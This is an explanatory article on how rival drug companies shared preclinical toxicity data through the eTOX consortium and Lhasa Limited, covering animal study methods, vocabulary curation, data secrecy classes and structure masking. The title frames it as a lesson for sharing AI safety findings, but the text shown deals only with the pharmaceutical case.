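# How rival drug companies pooled preclinical toxicity data, and what carries over to AI safety findings

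## What toxicity data drug companies hold, and why they kept it private

A preclinical toxicity study tests the safety of a candidate drug, usually in animals, before or alongside the first human trials. Large drug companies hold thousands of these studies. Many concern abandoned compounds, which are candidates the company has stopped developing for any reason. For decades each company kept its archive to itself. Since 2010, several consortia of rivals have pooled some of this material under agreed rules about who may see what. AI developers also hold safety findings that their competitors cannot see, so the drug companies' experience is relevant to them too.

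### One candidate and its animal studies

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline M3(R2) on non-clinical safety studies* (2009) sets out the rules that the European Union, Japan and the United States share. Before giving a compound to people, a company has to find out which organs it harms, how the harm grows with the dose, and whether it reverses when dosing stops. Companies learn this mainly from repeat-dose studies, in which they dose animals for weeks or months and pathologists then examine each organ.

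Companies run these studies in a rodent, usually a rat or mouse, and a second species, which is a dog, minipig or monkey. The NC3Rs' *Review of the use of two species in regulatory toxicology studies* is now re-examining the two-species requirement for long-term studies. A human trial of up to two weeks generally needs two weeks of dosing in both species, and one of up to six months needs animal studies at least as long as the trial. Longer trials normally need six months of dosing in the rodent and nine in the other species. Long animal studies therefore often run while people are already taking the drug.

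LY2811376 was a candidate drug for Alzheimer's disease from the American company Eli Lilly. It blocked BACE1, an enzyme that starts the production of amyloid beta, the protein that builds up in patients' brains. In 2009 Lilly began giving single doses of 5 to 500 mg to 61 healthy volunteers. They tolerated it well, and one 90 mg dose cut a form of amyloid beta in the spinal fluid by about half, according to the review *Novel Anti-Alzheimer's Therapeutic Molecules Targeting Amyloid Precursor Protein Processing*. As Lilly prepared the next trial, a study found that three months at a higher dose had badly damaged rats' pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that supports the retina, according to Alzforum's *Barcelona*. Lilly stopped dosing and called its volunteers in for eye examinations, which found nothing wrong.

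In a study of this kind, toxicologists divide the animals into groups that receive different daily doses, plus a control group that receives none. The top dose should be high enough to reveal harm. It can be as high as the animals tolerate, though the guideline generally accepts a limit of 1,000 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, or a dose that produces 50 times the exposure expected in patients. During the study, staff record weight, food intake and visible symptoms, and analyse the animals' blood. At the end, pathologists perform a full necropsy, in which they inspect and weigh the organs, then examine stained slices of tissue under the microscope (histopathology). Pognan, Steger-Hartmann and colleagues (2021), in *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management*, call histopathology the core of the study report.

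The control group matters because untreated laboratory animals also develop diseases, such as heart-muscle damage in some rats. For each finding, the report gives the number of affected animals in every dose group and in the controls, usually with a severity grade and often with an expert's judgement on whether the drug caused it.

Toxicologists use these tables to find the no-observed-adverse-effect level, the highest dose without a harmful effect. LY2811376 damaged rat retinas at 30 mg/kg and above, so the level for that finding had to be below 30 mg/kg. The company then calculates the safety margin by dividing the exposure measured in the animals' blood at the no-effect dose by the exposure it expects in patients. A small margin need not end a project. In its Q&A on the guideline, the European Medicines Agency tells companies to also consider whether doctors could monitor the harm, whether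 it would reverse, and how serious the disease is. Retinal damage counts against a drug under these criteria because the pigment epithelium does not grow back.

### Good records in poor archives

Toxicity studies are more dependable than most unpublished research because many follow Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a set of legal rules for conducting and documenting safety studies. The US drug regulator, the FDA, lists the US requirements in *Records and Reports*. A final report must describe the animals, the doses and the statistics, along with anything that may have affected the quality of the data. The study director signs it, a quality assurance unit adds its own statement, and the laboratory indexes and stores the raw data and specimens.

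The month-long toxicity studies that companies run to support a first human trial are more likely to follow Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) than their quick exploratory studies. *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* (Briggs, Barber and colleagues, 2014) reports on the first studies that companies donated to the European pooling project eTOX. Of the studies lasting 20 to 35 days, 77% were GLP studies. Of those shorter than 20 days, 66% were non-GLP, only partly GLP, or of unstated GLP status. The project's founding paper, *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology* (Briggs, Cases and colleagues, 2012), therefore overstated GLP compliance when it said that all the industry's preclinical toxicity studies had followed GLP since 1981.

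When a drug company abandons a compound, it keeps the toxicity reports in its archive. American rules require it to keep a study's records for only five years after submitting the study to the FDA, or two years after the study ends if it is never submitted, but companies have kept decades' worth of records. These results of past studies, called legacy data, were mostly on paper or in scanned PDFs. An inspector could trace any single study's conclusions back to the raw measurements, but nobody could count results across a thousand studies.

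According to the 2012 paper, none of the 13 companies in eTOX could tell from its own archive which kind of drug-induced liver damage was most common in its rats, or how often a finding in one species also appeared in another. Very few had paid to turn their reports into a searchable database, and the archives kept growing as the 13 companies together ran about 925 new repeat-dose studies a year.

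Even if the paper reports had been scanned, they would still have been hard to compare, because pathologists in different decades and companies had used different words for the same lesion. Novartis alone had about 20,000 terms in its preclinical safety database. Doses were also hard to compare, because toxicologists choose them separately for each compound. Newer studies are easier to handle because the FDA has required companies since December 2016 to submit animal results in a machine-readable format called SEND, the Standard for Exchange of Nonclinical Data. But SEND includes the measurements but not the experts' conclusions about them, and the requirement did not apply to older reports.

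### What a rival could learn from a report

Companies rarely publish these studies, partly because journal editors have little interest in routine toxicology and few readers care about a failed compound. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep the data private. A poster by Lhasa Limited (2022), the British non-profit that hosts several of the shared databases, lists what companies in a later European project agreed to hide about any substance that still mattered to them: the chemical structure, every name or code for the compound, its biological target, the disease it was meant to treat, the results of screening it against other targets, and the name of the company.

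A competitor's chemists can use a compound's structure to start designing related compounds. The target and the disease reveal where a company is investing its research effort, and the name identifies the company.

Companies still have reasons to keep toxicity data private after a project ends. One is that they seldom abandon an idea when they drop a compound. *BACE1 inhibitor drugs in clinical trials for Alzheimer’s disease* recounts that after LY2811376, Lilly moved on to LY2886721, a second BACE1 blocker that did not appear to harm the retina or brain in animals. A full file on the first compound would have shown competitors what to avoid when designing their own. A second reason, noted by the eTOX founders, is that a company may "re-discover" an old structure for a different disease.

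Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked the FDA for its files on drugs whose trials had stopped for safety reasons, and the manufacturer Schering fought the release of five of them. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food & Drug Administration* (1999), the D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, let the agency withhold information in four. Three of the four concerned one antifungal drug. Schering had used what it learned from that drug's failure to design a successor, which had just entered human trials. The fourth concerned an asthma drug. Unexpected effects in its toxicity and clinical studies had suggested that it worked by a different mechanism from the one Schering had assumed. A Schering scientist stated that a competitor with the same results could follow the company into the same new line of research.

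The asthma file is the more informative example because, according to the company, the safety results themselves would have revealed the strategy. But the company had an interest in secrecy, and nobody tested whether a competitor would have inferred the strategy from them.

Public Citizen replied that competitors would hardly want to copy studies that revealed a drug's hazards, and that secrecy could lead them to repeat dangerous trials unknowingly. The judges refused to weigh the benefit of preventing those repeat trials. In their view, the disclosure law exists to show citizens what the government is doing, not to spare other companies a mistake. They added that the FDA, which had seen Schering's results, could stop a competitor from starting a trial with a known risk. That would protect the volunteers, but the competitor would already have spent money and used animals, because a company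 must finish its first animal studies before it can ask to begin a trial. The law later changed slightly. Ropes & Gray's *Protecting Trade Secrets in FDA Submissions from FOIA Disclosure* (2025) explains that since 2016 an agency must also reasonably foresee harm from disclosure before it withholds a document.

Companies disagree about which data are most sensitive. Some eTOX members worried most about drugs already on the market, others about projects in development. Most members needed permission from research heads and patent departments for each structure or report. Data also become less sensitive with age, which is why Pognan and colleagues recommend collecting restricted studies early and opening them later.

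### What each company lost by not knowing

The eTOX founders cited a figure that about 35% of drug projects fail because of toxicity in preclinical studies. They were arguing for a data pool, so they had good reason to pick a large number, but even a much smaller one would mean a lot of wasted chemistry. Most companies had added a rough animal study of one or two weeks to guess how the expensive GLP study would turn out. The founders took how common this was as proof that the industry needed better ways to predict toxicity.

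Two methods of predicting toxicity depend directly on past studies. Read-across estimates a new compound's toxicity from data on similar compounds. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model uses statistics to predict a compound's biological effect from its chemical structure. Both methods need data on many compounds, including harmless ones, and are weak for chemistry that the data do not cover. The models of the time for toxicity to whole organs, such as the liver, were built from small public datasets and predicted poorly.

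Investigators also find it hard to tell on-target from off-target toxicity using one company's limited data, according to *How Shionogi and Bristol Myers Squibb Leverage Data Sharing*, from TransCelerate, an industry body that runs its own data pool. On-target toxicity is harm caused by a drug acting on its intended biological target, while off-target toxicity comes from the drug acting on something else. The difference determines what to do next, because a better molecule may avoid an off-target problem, but an on-target one threatens every drug of that type.

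Work on BACE1 shows how much a company can learn from other companies' failures. Lilly found eye damage with one compound. *Retinal Toxicity Induced by a Novel β-secretase Inhibitor in the Sprague-Dawley Rat* (Fielden, Werner and colleagues, 2015) reports thinning of the retina after a one-month study of a different compound at Amgen. Pfizer then saw abnormal granules in the eyes of rats within four days of starting them on a third.

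Blocking BACE1 did not cause the eye damage, although a shared target would normally be the suspect when three dissimilar molecules cause the same kind of injury. Lilly's and Pfizer's compounds also harmed the eyes of mice bred without BACE1. Zuhl, Nolan and colleagues (2016), in *Chemoproteomic profiling reveals that cathepsin D off-target activity drives ocular toxicity*, traced the damage to cathepsin D, an enzyme that helps the pigment epithelium digest worn-out parts of light-sensing cells. In the usual test on purified proteins, Pfizer's compound had appeared more than 200-fold selective for BACE1 over cathepsin D. In living cells, it blocked cathepsin D at about one eighty-sixth of the concentration that the test had indicated.

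Pfizer's team then tried its cell test on other BACE1 blockers. All four that were known to damage animals' eyes blocked cathepsin D strongly, while Lilly's safer successor blocked it only weakly. The team could make this comparison because Lilly and Amgen had published both their compounds and their failures, which most companies never do when they abandon a project. Pooled data can still mislead, since a table of the three companies' findings, without the results from the mice, would have pointed to the wrong cause.

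In 2008, a group of drug industry safety scientists recognised that their companies together held the largest collection of unpublished, high-quality animal toxicity data. They wanted to treat the data as precompetitive, meaning that rivals would agree to share them because they did not expect this to affect their sales. They hoped for fewer late-stage drug failures, better toxicity prediction and less animal testing. *Guidelines for FAIR sharing of preclinical safety and off-target pharmacology data* (Briggs, Bosc and colleagues, 2021) made much the same case, provided that companies share enough data and researchers can analyse them together.

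Two organisations turned the idea into a project. One was the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA), which represents the drug industry in Europe. *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction* (Cases, Briggs and colleagues, 2014) reports that EFPIA had identified the lack of accessible data as a significant obstacle to read-across and computer prediction. The other was the Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI), a partnership between EFPIA and the European Union that supported joint research by companies and universities. In 2008, IMI called for proposals to pool the companies' toxicity data. It received eleven and chose eTOX. Work began on 1 January 2010, once the companies had agreed how to share what they knew about their compounds without giving up their competitive advantage.

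## eTOX: how thirteen companies filled a shared database

### Partners and money

The drug companies signed up before they knew who would do the scientific work. In 2008 IMI announced 18 topics for its first round of projects, named the companies behind each one, and invited universities and small firms to bid. *Follow-up* (Ward, 2008) lists ten companies behind the topic that became eTOX, the prediction of toxicity by computer: AstraZeneca, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, Esteve, GlaxoSmithKline, Lundbeck, Novartis, Pfizer, Roche and UCB. Janssen had joined by the time work began. Sanofi and Servier joined later, and Ferran Sanz, the academic coordinator, said in Ellipse's *Habitual competitors are now working together to get better toxicity predictions* that the last two companies had asked to take part.

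These 13 companies worked with seven academic groups and five small firms at first, and with eleven groups and six firms by the end. Novartis, Bayer and a medical research institute in Barcelona led the project.

In the 2008 list, the companies expected to contribute €5 million over five years and IMI about €4 million, making this the cheapest of the list's 13 research topics. When the project started, IMIM (2010), the Barcelona institute, put the total at €13 million. Extra funding later extended the project to seven years, ending in December 2016, and raised the total to €18.7 million.

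Under IMI's rules, as the European Commission explained them, universities and small firms received public grants, while the drug companies received none and bore their own costs. The companies contributed in kind, by supplying staff and paying for work themselves. Briggs and colleagues give the €18.7 million only as a total, so the best guide to how the two sides divided the cost is the 2008 plan, which put the companies' share at about 55%. The industry's share of the whole first round was also about 55%. Healthcare in Europe's *246 Million Euros for faster medicine development* reports €136 million in kind from industry and €110 million from the Commission.

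### How a report reached the database

The partners limited the pool to small molecules, leaving out biological drugs. They started with repeat-dose studies of one to four weeks, partly because companies use these to set doses for first human trials and partly because the partners expected the archives to hold more of these studies than any other kind.

Before a company could share a study, such as a four-week rat study of an abandoned compound filed on paper, it had to clear the study internally for release, on both legal and commercial grounds. The company also chose a secrecy class, which determined whether the other members would see the compound's structure or only the toxicity results.

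Someone then had to turn the report into database entries. Having the companies' own staff extract the data by hand had already proved slow and expensive, so the partners tested outside contractors. They gave several contractors a few very different reports and compared them on quality, capacity, confidentiality, speed and price. They shortlisted three, and each company could hire one of these or do the work itself. The test also raised many questions about how to fill in the database, and the partners turned the answers into a data entry guide.

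For the rat study, the contractor copied the report's counts, severity grades and expert judgements for the controls and for each dose group and sex. It entered blood test results as group averages with the spread around them. It also entered results that showed no change, because predictive models need harmless results too. The entry therefore consisted mostly of group summaries, with few records of individual animals.

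The company checked the contractor's work, split it into confidential and non-confidential files, and sent them over a secure connection to Lhasa Limited, the project's honest broker (a neutral host that releases data only on terms the owner has accepted). Lhasa loaded the confidential files into a separate database. Its staff then checked all the entries against the guide, including how the company had drawn the molecule. Chemists can draw the same compound in several ways, for example with or without the salt it comes in, and unless everyone follows the same rules, two companies' studies of the same compound will look like studies of different compounds.

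After that, scientists translated the report's wording into a common vocabulary, and the study appeared in Lhasa's next release of the database. In 2014 the first release came out on 8 April and the second in August. According to Cases and colleagues, the partners tracked the reports with a worksheet that each company filled in every month. It had a line for every report, giving the dates it entered the process, went to the contractor and went to Lhasa, and the release in which it appeared.

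Errors still got through, and software that the consortium later wrote to look for inconsistencies found some that nobody had noticed. In the final year, the partners put off collecting studies of genetic damage and reproductive harm so that they could finish checking the data they already had.

### A common vocabulary

The companies' pathologists had no common wording, so a user who searched the database for liver necrosis (the death of liver tissue) could miss a study that called it "hepatocellular necrosis". The reports were also in many languages, as a coordinator of the academic work recalls in Ellipse's *Manuel Pastor*. Most of the companies did not have a list of the terms their own pathologists used. The partners therefore told the contractors to copy each term exactly as written, and reconciled the terms afterwards.

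Earlier vocabularies had treated "liver necrosis" as a single term, so they needed a separate necrosis term for every organ where it can occur. The eTOX scientists recorded the organ and the finding separately, which let users search for necrosis anywhere in the body or for any kind of damage to the liver. They also arranged the terms in a hierarchy. "Chronic inflammation" comes under "inflammation", so a user can count a precise report and a vague one together.

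Organ names were fairly easy to match. The team started from an existing list of mouse anatomy, which covered almost 90% of the 1,600 anatomical terms in Novartis's database. About 150 needed new entries. The team found no suitable public vocabulary for damage seen under the microscope, so it built one from scratch with pathologists from Novartis and GlaxoSmithKline.

Novartis also wrote OntoBrowser, the software used for the translation. It showed each new term from the reports to a curator, who either matched it to an existing preferred term or created a new one. A second scientist had to approve the choice. The database kept the original wording next to the preferred term, so users could check a translation against what the pathologist had written.

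Translating the terms was slow work, and pathologists from four companies met every two weeks to do it. By the April 2014 release, the curators had dealt with 98% of the terms for organs and 80% of those for blood chemistry, but only 67% of those for microscopic damage. Briggs and colleagues used that release to rank the most common kinds of damage, but they had to leave out the untranslated terms and called the ranking preliminary.

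By the end of the project, the curators had reduced 105,000 original terms to 7,300, according to Sanz, Pognan and colleagues in *Legacy data sharing to improve drug safety assessment*. An IMI summary, which the University of Vienna, a project partner, reposted as *eTOX*, gives a reduction from more than 80,000 terms to under 7,000 and may rest on an earlier count. On either count, each preferred term replaced an average of about a dozen or more original terms.

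### How fast the database grew

At the start of the project, the partners surveyed the companies' archives and estimated that they held 10,736 suitable reports on about 1,900 chemical structures. The table below shows what happened to these reports. The figures for the survey and for March 2012 come from a description of the project that Briggs and colleagues published that month, and those for April 2014 come from a later analysis of the database by Briggs and colleagues. The figures for the end of 2012 and for August 2014 come from Cases and colleagues. The last row combines figures from Sanz and colleagues and the eTOX Consortium's *IMI1 Final Project Report* (2017).

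| Date | Reports on their way | In the shared database |
|---|---|---|
| Opening survey | About 10,736 eligible | None |
| March 2012 | 2,091 identified for sharing, 1,648 sent to contractors, 106 extracted | 15 reports |
| End of 2012 | 2,904 cleared, 2,087 extracted | 1,073 study records on 160 substances |
| April 2014 | 3,970 extracted and donated | 3,393 studies on 1,214 compounds |
| August 2014 | No figure | 4,291 study records on 1,403 substances, from 3,046 reports |
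| December 2016 | Over 7,500 cleared, over 7,000 extracted | 8,196 studies on 1,947 compounds |

There are more studies than reports because one report can cover several studies. The April 2014 count of 3,970 reports is higher than the August count of 3,046, probably because the April count includes reports that companies had handed over but Lhasa had not yet released.

The final counts also differ: Sanz and colleagues give 8,196 studies, and the eTOX Consortium gives 8,047. The consortium separately mentions 68 studies of cancer, 43 of effects on vital functions such as heartbeat and breathing, and 38 of skin allergy. These add up to 149, which is the difference between the two counts, so very likely the consortium's count leaves them out and the other includes them.

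The project added about 30 study records a month in its first three years, about 160 a month from the end of 2012 to August 2014, and about 140 a month from then until it ended. If it had stopped after five years, as first planned, the database would have had only about 60% of its final contents.

Sanz and colleagues say that a snowball effect, and trust built by working together, helped the companies overcome their reluctance to share. The jump after 2012 fits that explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that the contractors needed time to get going. The published counts are not enough to tell the two apart.

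The survey counted 10,736 reports and 1,900 structures, all from studies of one to four weeks. The final database held about 6,100 studies lasting 28 days or less, about 74% of its total, which is a little over half the number of reports in the survey. The companies probably handed over a smaller share of their old archives than that, since they were running hundreds of new studies every year and hoped to contribute most of those as well. The database's total of 1,947 compounds can't be compared directly with the survey's 1,900 structures, because the database also included longer studies.

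The later reports also raised the average number of studies per compound from three to just over four. Between August 2014 and the end of the project, the number of studies nearly doubled, while the number of compounds rose by only 39%.

### Why it took so long

In March 2012, more than two years into the project, extraction was delaying the database. The companies had sent contractors 1,648 reports and had received 106 back. The partners expected modellers to have most of the 2,091 identified reports by the end of that year. Extraction sped up and reached 2,087 reports, but the release at the end of the year contained only 1,073 study records, and about half the companies had contributed nothing to it.

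By the end of the project, contractors and companies had extracted data from more than 7,000 of the roughly 7,500 cleared reports, so the companies would have had to clear more reports to add many more to the database.

Getting permission case by case slowed clearance. In some companies, staff needed approval for each new report even if the company had already shared the compound's structure. A compound with a two-week rat study, a four-week rat study and a four-week dog study could therefore go through the same offices three times.

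Lhasa's Katharine Briggs, in *Big data for understanding small molecules; a case study*, put much of the blame on the companies' legal and patent departments, which often made the decision. They saw the risks of sharing but none of the benefits, so they refused by default. The scientists could not easily argue back, because nobody could show that the data were useful until companies had donated them. The scientists asked the project for a short summary to show to senior managers and the departments that gave permission. Briggs works for the organisation that was waiting for the data, and a company lawyer might tell the story differently, since a structure released by mistake could not be taken back.

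Bayer avoided case-by-case decisions by working out a general permission. Briggs describes what is probably the same procedure, without naming the company. The company in Briggs's account sorted compounds by whether they were on the market, abandoned, in development, or the subject of product liability claims, and used that status to decide whether to share the data fully or with restrictions. Staff could apply the rule to a whole group of reports without discussing each one separately.

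The secrecy classes caused a second delay. Each company decided which of its data were confidential, and the project had set no target for how much should be open. Modellers could use the open data at once, but they needed a secrecy agreement with the owner before working on confidential data. In 2012 Briggs and colleagues estimated that the partners could fully share only about 20% of the data sets. In the final database, 75% of the compounds had disclosed structures. That percentage is much higher, but it leaves out every study that a company never cleared, so it is a poor measure of how open the companies were with their archives as a whole.

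Some companies also contributed less than they should have. The eTOX Consortium mentions this in half a sentence of its final report, without saying which companies, how much they fell short, or whether the shortfall was in reports, money or staff time. It cites the shortfall as a reason for good legal coordination in every phase of such a project.

According to the same report, if the partners started again, they would agree at the outset on a reasonable proportion of data for everyone to share openly. They would also use confidentiality agreements earlier, so that work could go ahead while the lawyers were still deciding. During the project they wrote a standard procedure for outsiders who asked for data. In hindsight, they thought their own modellers should have had a standard procedure for requesting confidential data from the first day.

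Several other lessons concern management. The partners redesigned the database several times as new kinds of data arrived, and they concluded that checking the data thoroughly at the start would have helped them design it. They thought a chief technical officer might have cleared bottlenecks sooner. They also regretted planning so late for the period after the grant, which the original proposal omitted and which came up only when they applied for the extension.

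These are the partners' own judgements, in a report to their funder, and the partners did not test any of the remedies during eTOX. The advice about clearance has the most support from later experience. In 2022 Lhasa Limited reported that internal clearance was still "a significant hurdle" in the successor project, eTRANSAFE, although some companies had adopted a standard procedure for it.

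## eTOX: the honest broker and the terms of ownership

### A charity that already ran data clubs

Thirteen rival companies needed an organization that didn't compete with them to hold their reports, and they chose Lhasa Limited. Pfizer's *Consortium Established to Support ICH M7 Compliance* (2017) describes Lhasa as a not-for-profit educational charity dating from 1983. Lhasa makes software that predicts how chemicals behave in the body. It does not develop drugs, so it had no use for the companies' compounds.

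In 2012, Briggs and colleagues gave two practical reasons for choosing Lhasa. It had run data-sharing projects before, and it already had a searchable toxicity database, Vitic Nexus, that it could adapt for eTOX. Cases and colleagues added its reputation for keeping data confidential. Lhasa staff helped write both papers, but drug companies had been trusting Lhasa with data for years.

At first, companies gave Lhasa data to improve Derek Nexus, its program for predicting toxicity from a chemical structure. Lhasa's scientists turned the data into general warnings about particular groups of atoms, and other users saw only the warnings. The donor benefited because the program became better at predicting toxicity for the kind of chemistry the donor worked on. Later, according to Lhasa Limited's *The Importance of Pre-competitive Collaborations*, groups of companies began to let each other see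 the structures and results themselves.

Two of these clubs gave Lhasa the experience that the eTOX founders cited. One covers intermediates, which are chemicals a company makes while producing a drug and which can remain in it as impurities. Members share the results of tests for whether these chemicals cause mutations. Some results come from members' own files, and others come from testing commercially available compounds chosen to fill gaps in the data. Lhasa removes the donors' names. The 2025 release had 41,775 records on 2,253 substances, according to Lhasa Limited's *Driving scientific progress*. The other club covers excipients, which are ingredients other than the drug, such as the liquid that carries it. A toxicologist can look up how well animals tolerated a liquid before using it in a new study.

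A third club began in 2017, the year after eTOX ended. Nine companies pooled their limits on how much of a leftover solvent or reagent a patient can safely take in each day. Companies have to calculate these limits, and they had been doing so separately for the same chemicals and could reach different answers. Krista Dobo of Pfizer expected regulators to be less likely to reject a limit if several companies presented the same one.

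Sharing was fairly easy in these clubs because companies do not compete over common solvents. In eTOX, Lhasa had to hold data on the drug candidates themselves.

### The nitrosamine pool

Lhasa's best-known recent club grew out of a contamination scare. In July 2018 the FDA announced a recall of several medicines containing valsartan, which treats high blood pressure and heart failure. A change in the manufacturing process had contaminated them with NDMA, a chemical that may cause cancer. NDMA is a nitrosamine, and nitrosamine contamination was later found in other drugs, including the diabetes drug metformin.

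Regulators now require companies to assess the nitrosamine risk of every medicine on the market. Lhasa Limited's *Complex nitrosamines data sharing* explains that this drew attention to a less familiar group of nitrosamines, whose structures resemble the drugs they contaminate. Little or no public toxicity data existed for this group, so companies had to assume the worst, and the resulting limits were too low to meet.

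In 2021 Lhasa started a pool for results of the Ames test, which uses bacteria to find out whether a chemical causes mutations. The announcement *1st release of Lhasa 'Complex Nitrosamines' data sharing initiative* reported six members, with four more joining. Membership later reached 14, according to *How data sharing is advancing understanding of NDSRIs*, by Cosby, Werner and colleagues. The pool is small, with 85 complex nitrosamines according to Lhasa Limited's *Supporting the global challenge of nitrosamine risk assessment through data sharing* (2024).

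Even a small pool can save work, because only one member has to test each compound. In Lhasa Limited's *Mitigating the risks of NDSRI's through data sharing*, Jörg Schlingemann of Merck gave this as a reason for joining. Andy Teasdale of AstraZeneca went further and credited the pool with making possible the Carcinogenic Potency Categorization Approach, a method for estimating from a nitrosamine's structure how strongly it might cause cancer. Both comments come from Lhasa's promotional material, and Teasdale had worked with Lhasa on an earlier product, so outside confirmation would strengthen his claim.

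*Data sharing for the Cross-Pharma Complex Nitrosamines Collaborative Project* (Glowienke, 2024) is an example of what members hand over. In it, Novartis released one test result on one nitrosamine, with the signed project terms attached. The compound's structure was already public, according to the record. Companies had less to hide in this project than in eTOX, since the contaminated drugs were already on sale, and more reason to share, because regulators wanted answers from all of them at once.

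### What the broker did and what it could see

According to the eTOX Consortium, Lhasa signed a separate non-disclosure agreement with each company. This took 13 agreements, compared with the 78 needed if every pair of companies had signed one. All the partners also signed a common project agreement.

Lhasa controlled who could open the separate database of confidential files. A university modeller who wanted the hidden structures of compounds from five companies that had damaged rats' kidneys, for example, would have needed a secrecy agreement with each company. Lhasa kept track of the agreements and gave access only to the data they covered.

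Requests from outside the project followed a longer route. By 2014 several outsiders had asked for data, for example to check proposed step-by-step explanations of how chemicals cause harm. An outsider wrote to Lhasa and to either a project partner or the executive committee. A data access officer then looked up how the owners had classified the data, and a scientific review produced a recommendation. The owner made the final decision, so Lhasa had no authority to release anything on its own. If the owner agreed, it either ran the search itself or sent the data.

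But Lhasa could see everything that the companies hid from each other, except data they never submitted. Its staff handled the confidential structures when they checked each entry. In August 2014, 515 of the 1,403 substances in the database were confidential. Lhasa also hosted the online search service, so a company that searched for compounds similar to its own new molecule would have sent that molecule's structure to Lhasa's computers.

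This made Lhasa an obvious place to attack. *Perspective on Data-Sharing Requirements for the Necessary Evolution of Drug Development* (Barrett, 2020) warns that honest brokers become targets for hackers and malicious insiders. It mainly discusses brokers for clinical trial data, which hold patient records, but the danger is the same. A thief inside Lhasa's confidential database could have taken several companies' hidden structures at once.

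After a leak, the companies could have sued for breach of contract, but a court could not have made the structures secret again, and Lhasa, as a charity, might not have been able to pay for a ruined drug project. Barrett noted that the legal liability of honest brokers was still not fully known in 2020, ten years after eTOX began. Lhasa had a strong reason to be careful, since it would probably have lost its other clubs if it had leaked data. Neither the consortium's final report nor the retrospective by Sanz and colleagues mentions a leak, though the partners would have had little reason to publicize one.

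If Lhasa had instead closed down, the damage would have been smaller, because the companies still had their original reports. From January 2017 they could also install the final version of the system on their own computers.

### Four classes of data

Each company sorted its data into four classes. The table follows the definitions that Cases and colleagues published in 2014.

| Class | Outsiders | Other members | Project modellers | Lhasa |
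|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Structure and results, on request | Structure and results | Structure and results | Structure and results |
| Non-confidential | Nothing, unless the owner agrees | Structure and results | Structure and results | Structure and results |
| Confidential | Nothing, unless the owner agrees | Toxicity results only | Toxicity results, and the hidden part under a secrecy agreement | Everything the owner submits |
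| Private | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

In a hypothetical case, a company developed a compound, QX-7, for asthma and then abandoned it. In a four-week study, the top dose damaged rats' kidneys. A toxicologist at a rival company is worried about a new molecule with the same unusual ring of atoms.

If QX-7 is public, the toxicologist can search for the ring, find the compound and read the results, and so can a university researcher outside eTOX.

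If the owner makes QX-7 non-confidential, the toxicologist sees the same entry, but the university researcher has to ask and may be refused. The toxicologist can compare the doses, see how severe the damage was, and decide to check early how the new molecule affects the kidneys.

Making QX-7 confidential removes most of its value for read-across. A search for the ring finds nothing, because the members' database has no structure to match. A search for kidney damage in rats finds the study, with its doses and results, but the toxicologist cannot tell that the compound resembles the new molecule. The entry can still help show how common kidney damage is. A modeller who signs an agreement with the owner can also use the hidden structure to build a model.

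If QX-7 stays private, its study never leaves the company. The owner can still use the study to test a finished eTOX model by entering QX-7's structure and seeing whether the model predicts kidney damage. The test is fair because nobody could have used the study to build the model.

The partners' descriptions of the confidential class differ. In 2012, Briggs and colleagues wrote that only the owner would have access to confidential data, apart from modellers with an agreement. Two years later, Cases and colleagues wrote that all members could see the toxicity results. The database matched the later description. Briggs and colleagues later reported that the April 2014 release contained 737 compounds with structures and 477 with their structures removed. A company could therefore share a study while keeping the compound secret.

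The hidden share fell from 37% of substances in August 2014 to about 25% of compounds at the end of the project. Either the companies were more open with their later contributions, or they reclassified some of the earlier ones. Even when a compound was disclosed, members often did not learn its biological target, since the final database gave targets for only 44% of its compounds. In eTRANSAFE, companies could hide individual fields of a record.

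### Hiding a structure inside numbers

Modellers need some description of each molecule to build a QSAR model, so simply removing the structures would have made the confidential data useless to them. The partners hoped to avoid this problem with structure masking.

Chemists' software can turn a molecule into a long list of numbers called descriptors. Some measure properties of the whole molecule, and others form a fingerprint, which records the small groups of atoms in the molecule. A model works from these numbers and doesn't need a drawing, so the partners looked for a way to give modellers the numbers without letting them work out the molecule.

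*Development of an Infrastructure for the Prediction of Biological Endpoints*, a later account by eTOX modellers, reports excellent results from a simple method, which was to put the descriptors in a random order and use the same order for every compound. A model can still learn that high values in the 212th column go with liver damage, but someone reading the list can't tell what that column measures. The modellers also considered the method resistant to brute-force attacks, in which an attacker generates huge numbers of possible molecules and looks for one that fits.

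Companies that want to combine their data must all shuffle the descriptors in the same way, or the columns will not match. *Neuraldecipher*, a 2020 paper on recovering structures from fingerprints, points out that the companies must then share the shuffling scheme with each other. Anyone who has the scheme can undo the protection by putting the numbers back in their original order.

A broker could avoid that problem by keeping the scheme secret and shuffling everybody's data itself. But to get a prediction for a new molecule, a company has to shuffle that molecule's descriptors too, so it must either get the scheme from the broker or send the broker the molecule. The companies still need somebody they can trust, although fewer people see the structures.

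The eTOX partners had reached a similar conclusion by 2012. They tested several masking methods and decided that none gave enough protection on its own. They expected better protection from combining masking with a trusted partner.

Chemists have since become less confident that unshuffled descriptors can hide a molecule. *Neuraldecipher* describes a way to reconstruct a molecule's structure from its extended-connectivity fingerprint, a common descriptor that records the surroundings of each atom. The paper also reviews an earlier method that used a genetic algorithm. The algorithm generates molecules, keeps those whose descriptors are closest to the target's, alters them slightly and repeats the process.

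An attacker can sometimes identify a compound from much less than a fingerprint. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, a 2026 paper, traces this research back to a 2005 American Chemical Society symposium on exchanging chemical data without revealing structures. Chemists found that even minimal information, such as molecular mass, could expose a compound. The finding made people more reluctant to share pharmaceutical data. Researchers later tried to establish which descriptors were safe to share.

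Some chemists have proposed descriptions so vague that many different molecules fit them. These are harder to reverse, but they also give a model less to learn from. How much of a masked structure someone can recover depends on the descriptors, on whether the attacker has the shuffling scheme, and on what else the attacker knows. A rival drug company would have an advantage, since its chemists already know what kinds of molecules tend to work on a given target.

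Because masking could fail, everyone in the project also signed an agreement not to try to reverse-engineer any masked structures they received.

### Keeping searches inside the company

The companies also had to protect the molecules they were asking about. A toxicologist who looks up a new candidate reveals its structure to whoever runs the search, and a candidate still in development may be worth far more than an abandoned one.

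During development, members used eTOXsys, the project's software for searching the database and running the predictive models, over the internet. Different partners ran different parts of it, so a company that wanted predictions for a new molecule would have had to submit it to several organisations' servers. The plan was therefore to install the whole system inside each company.

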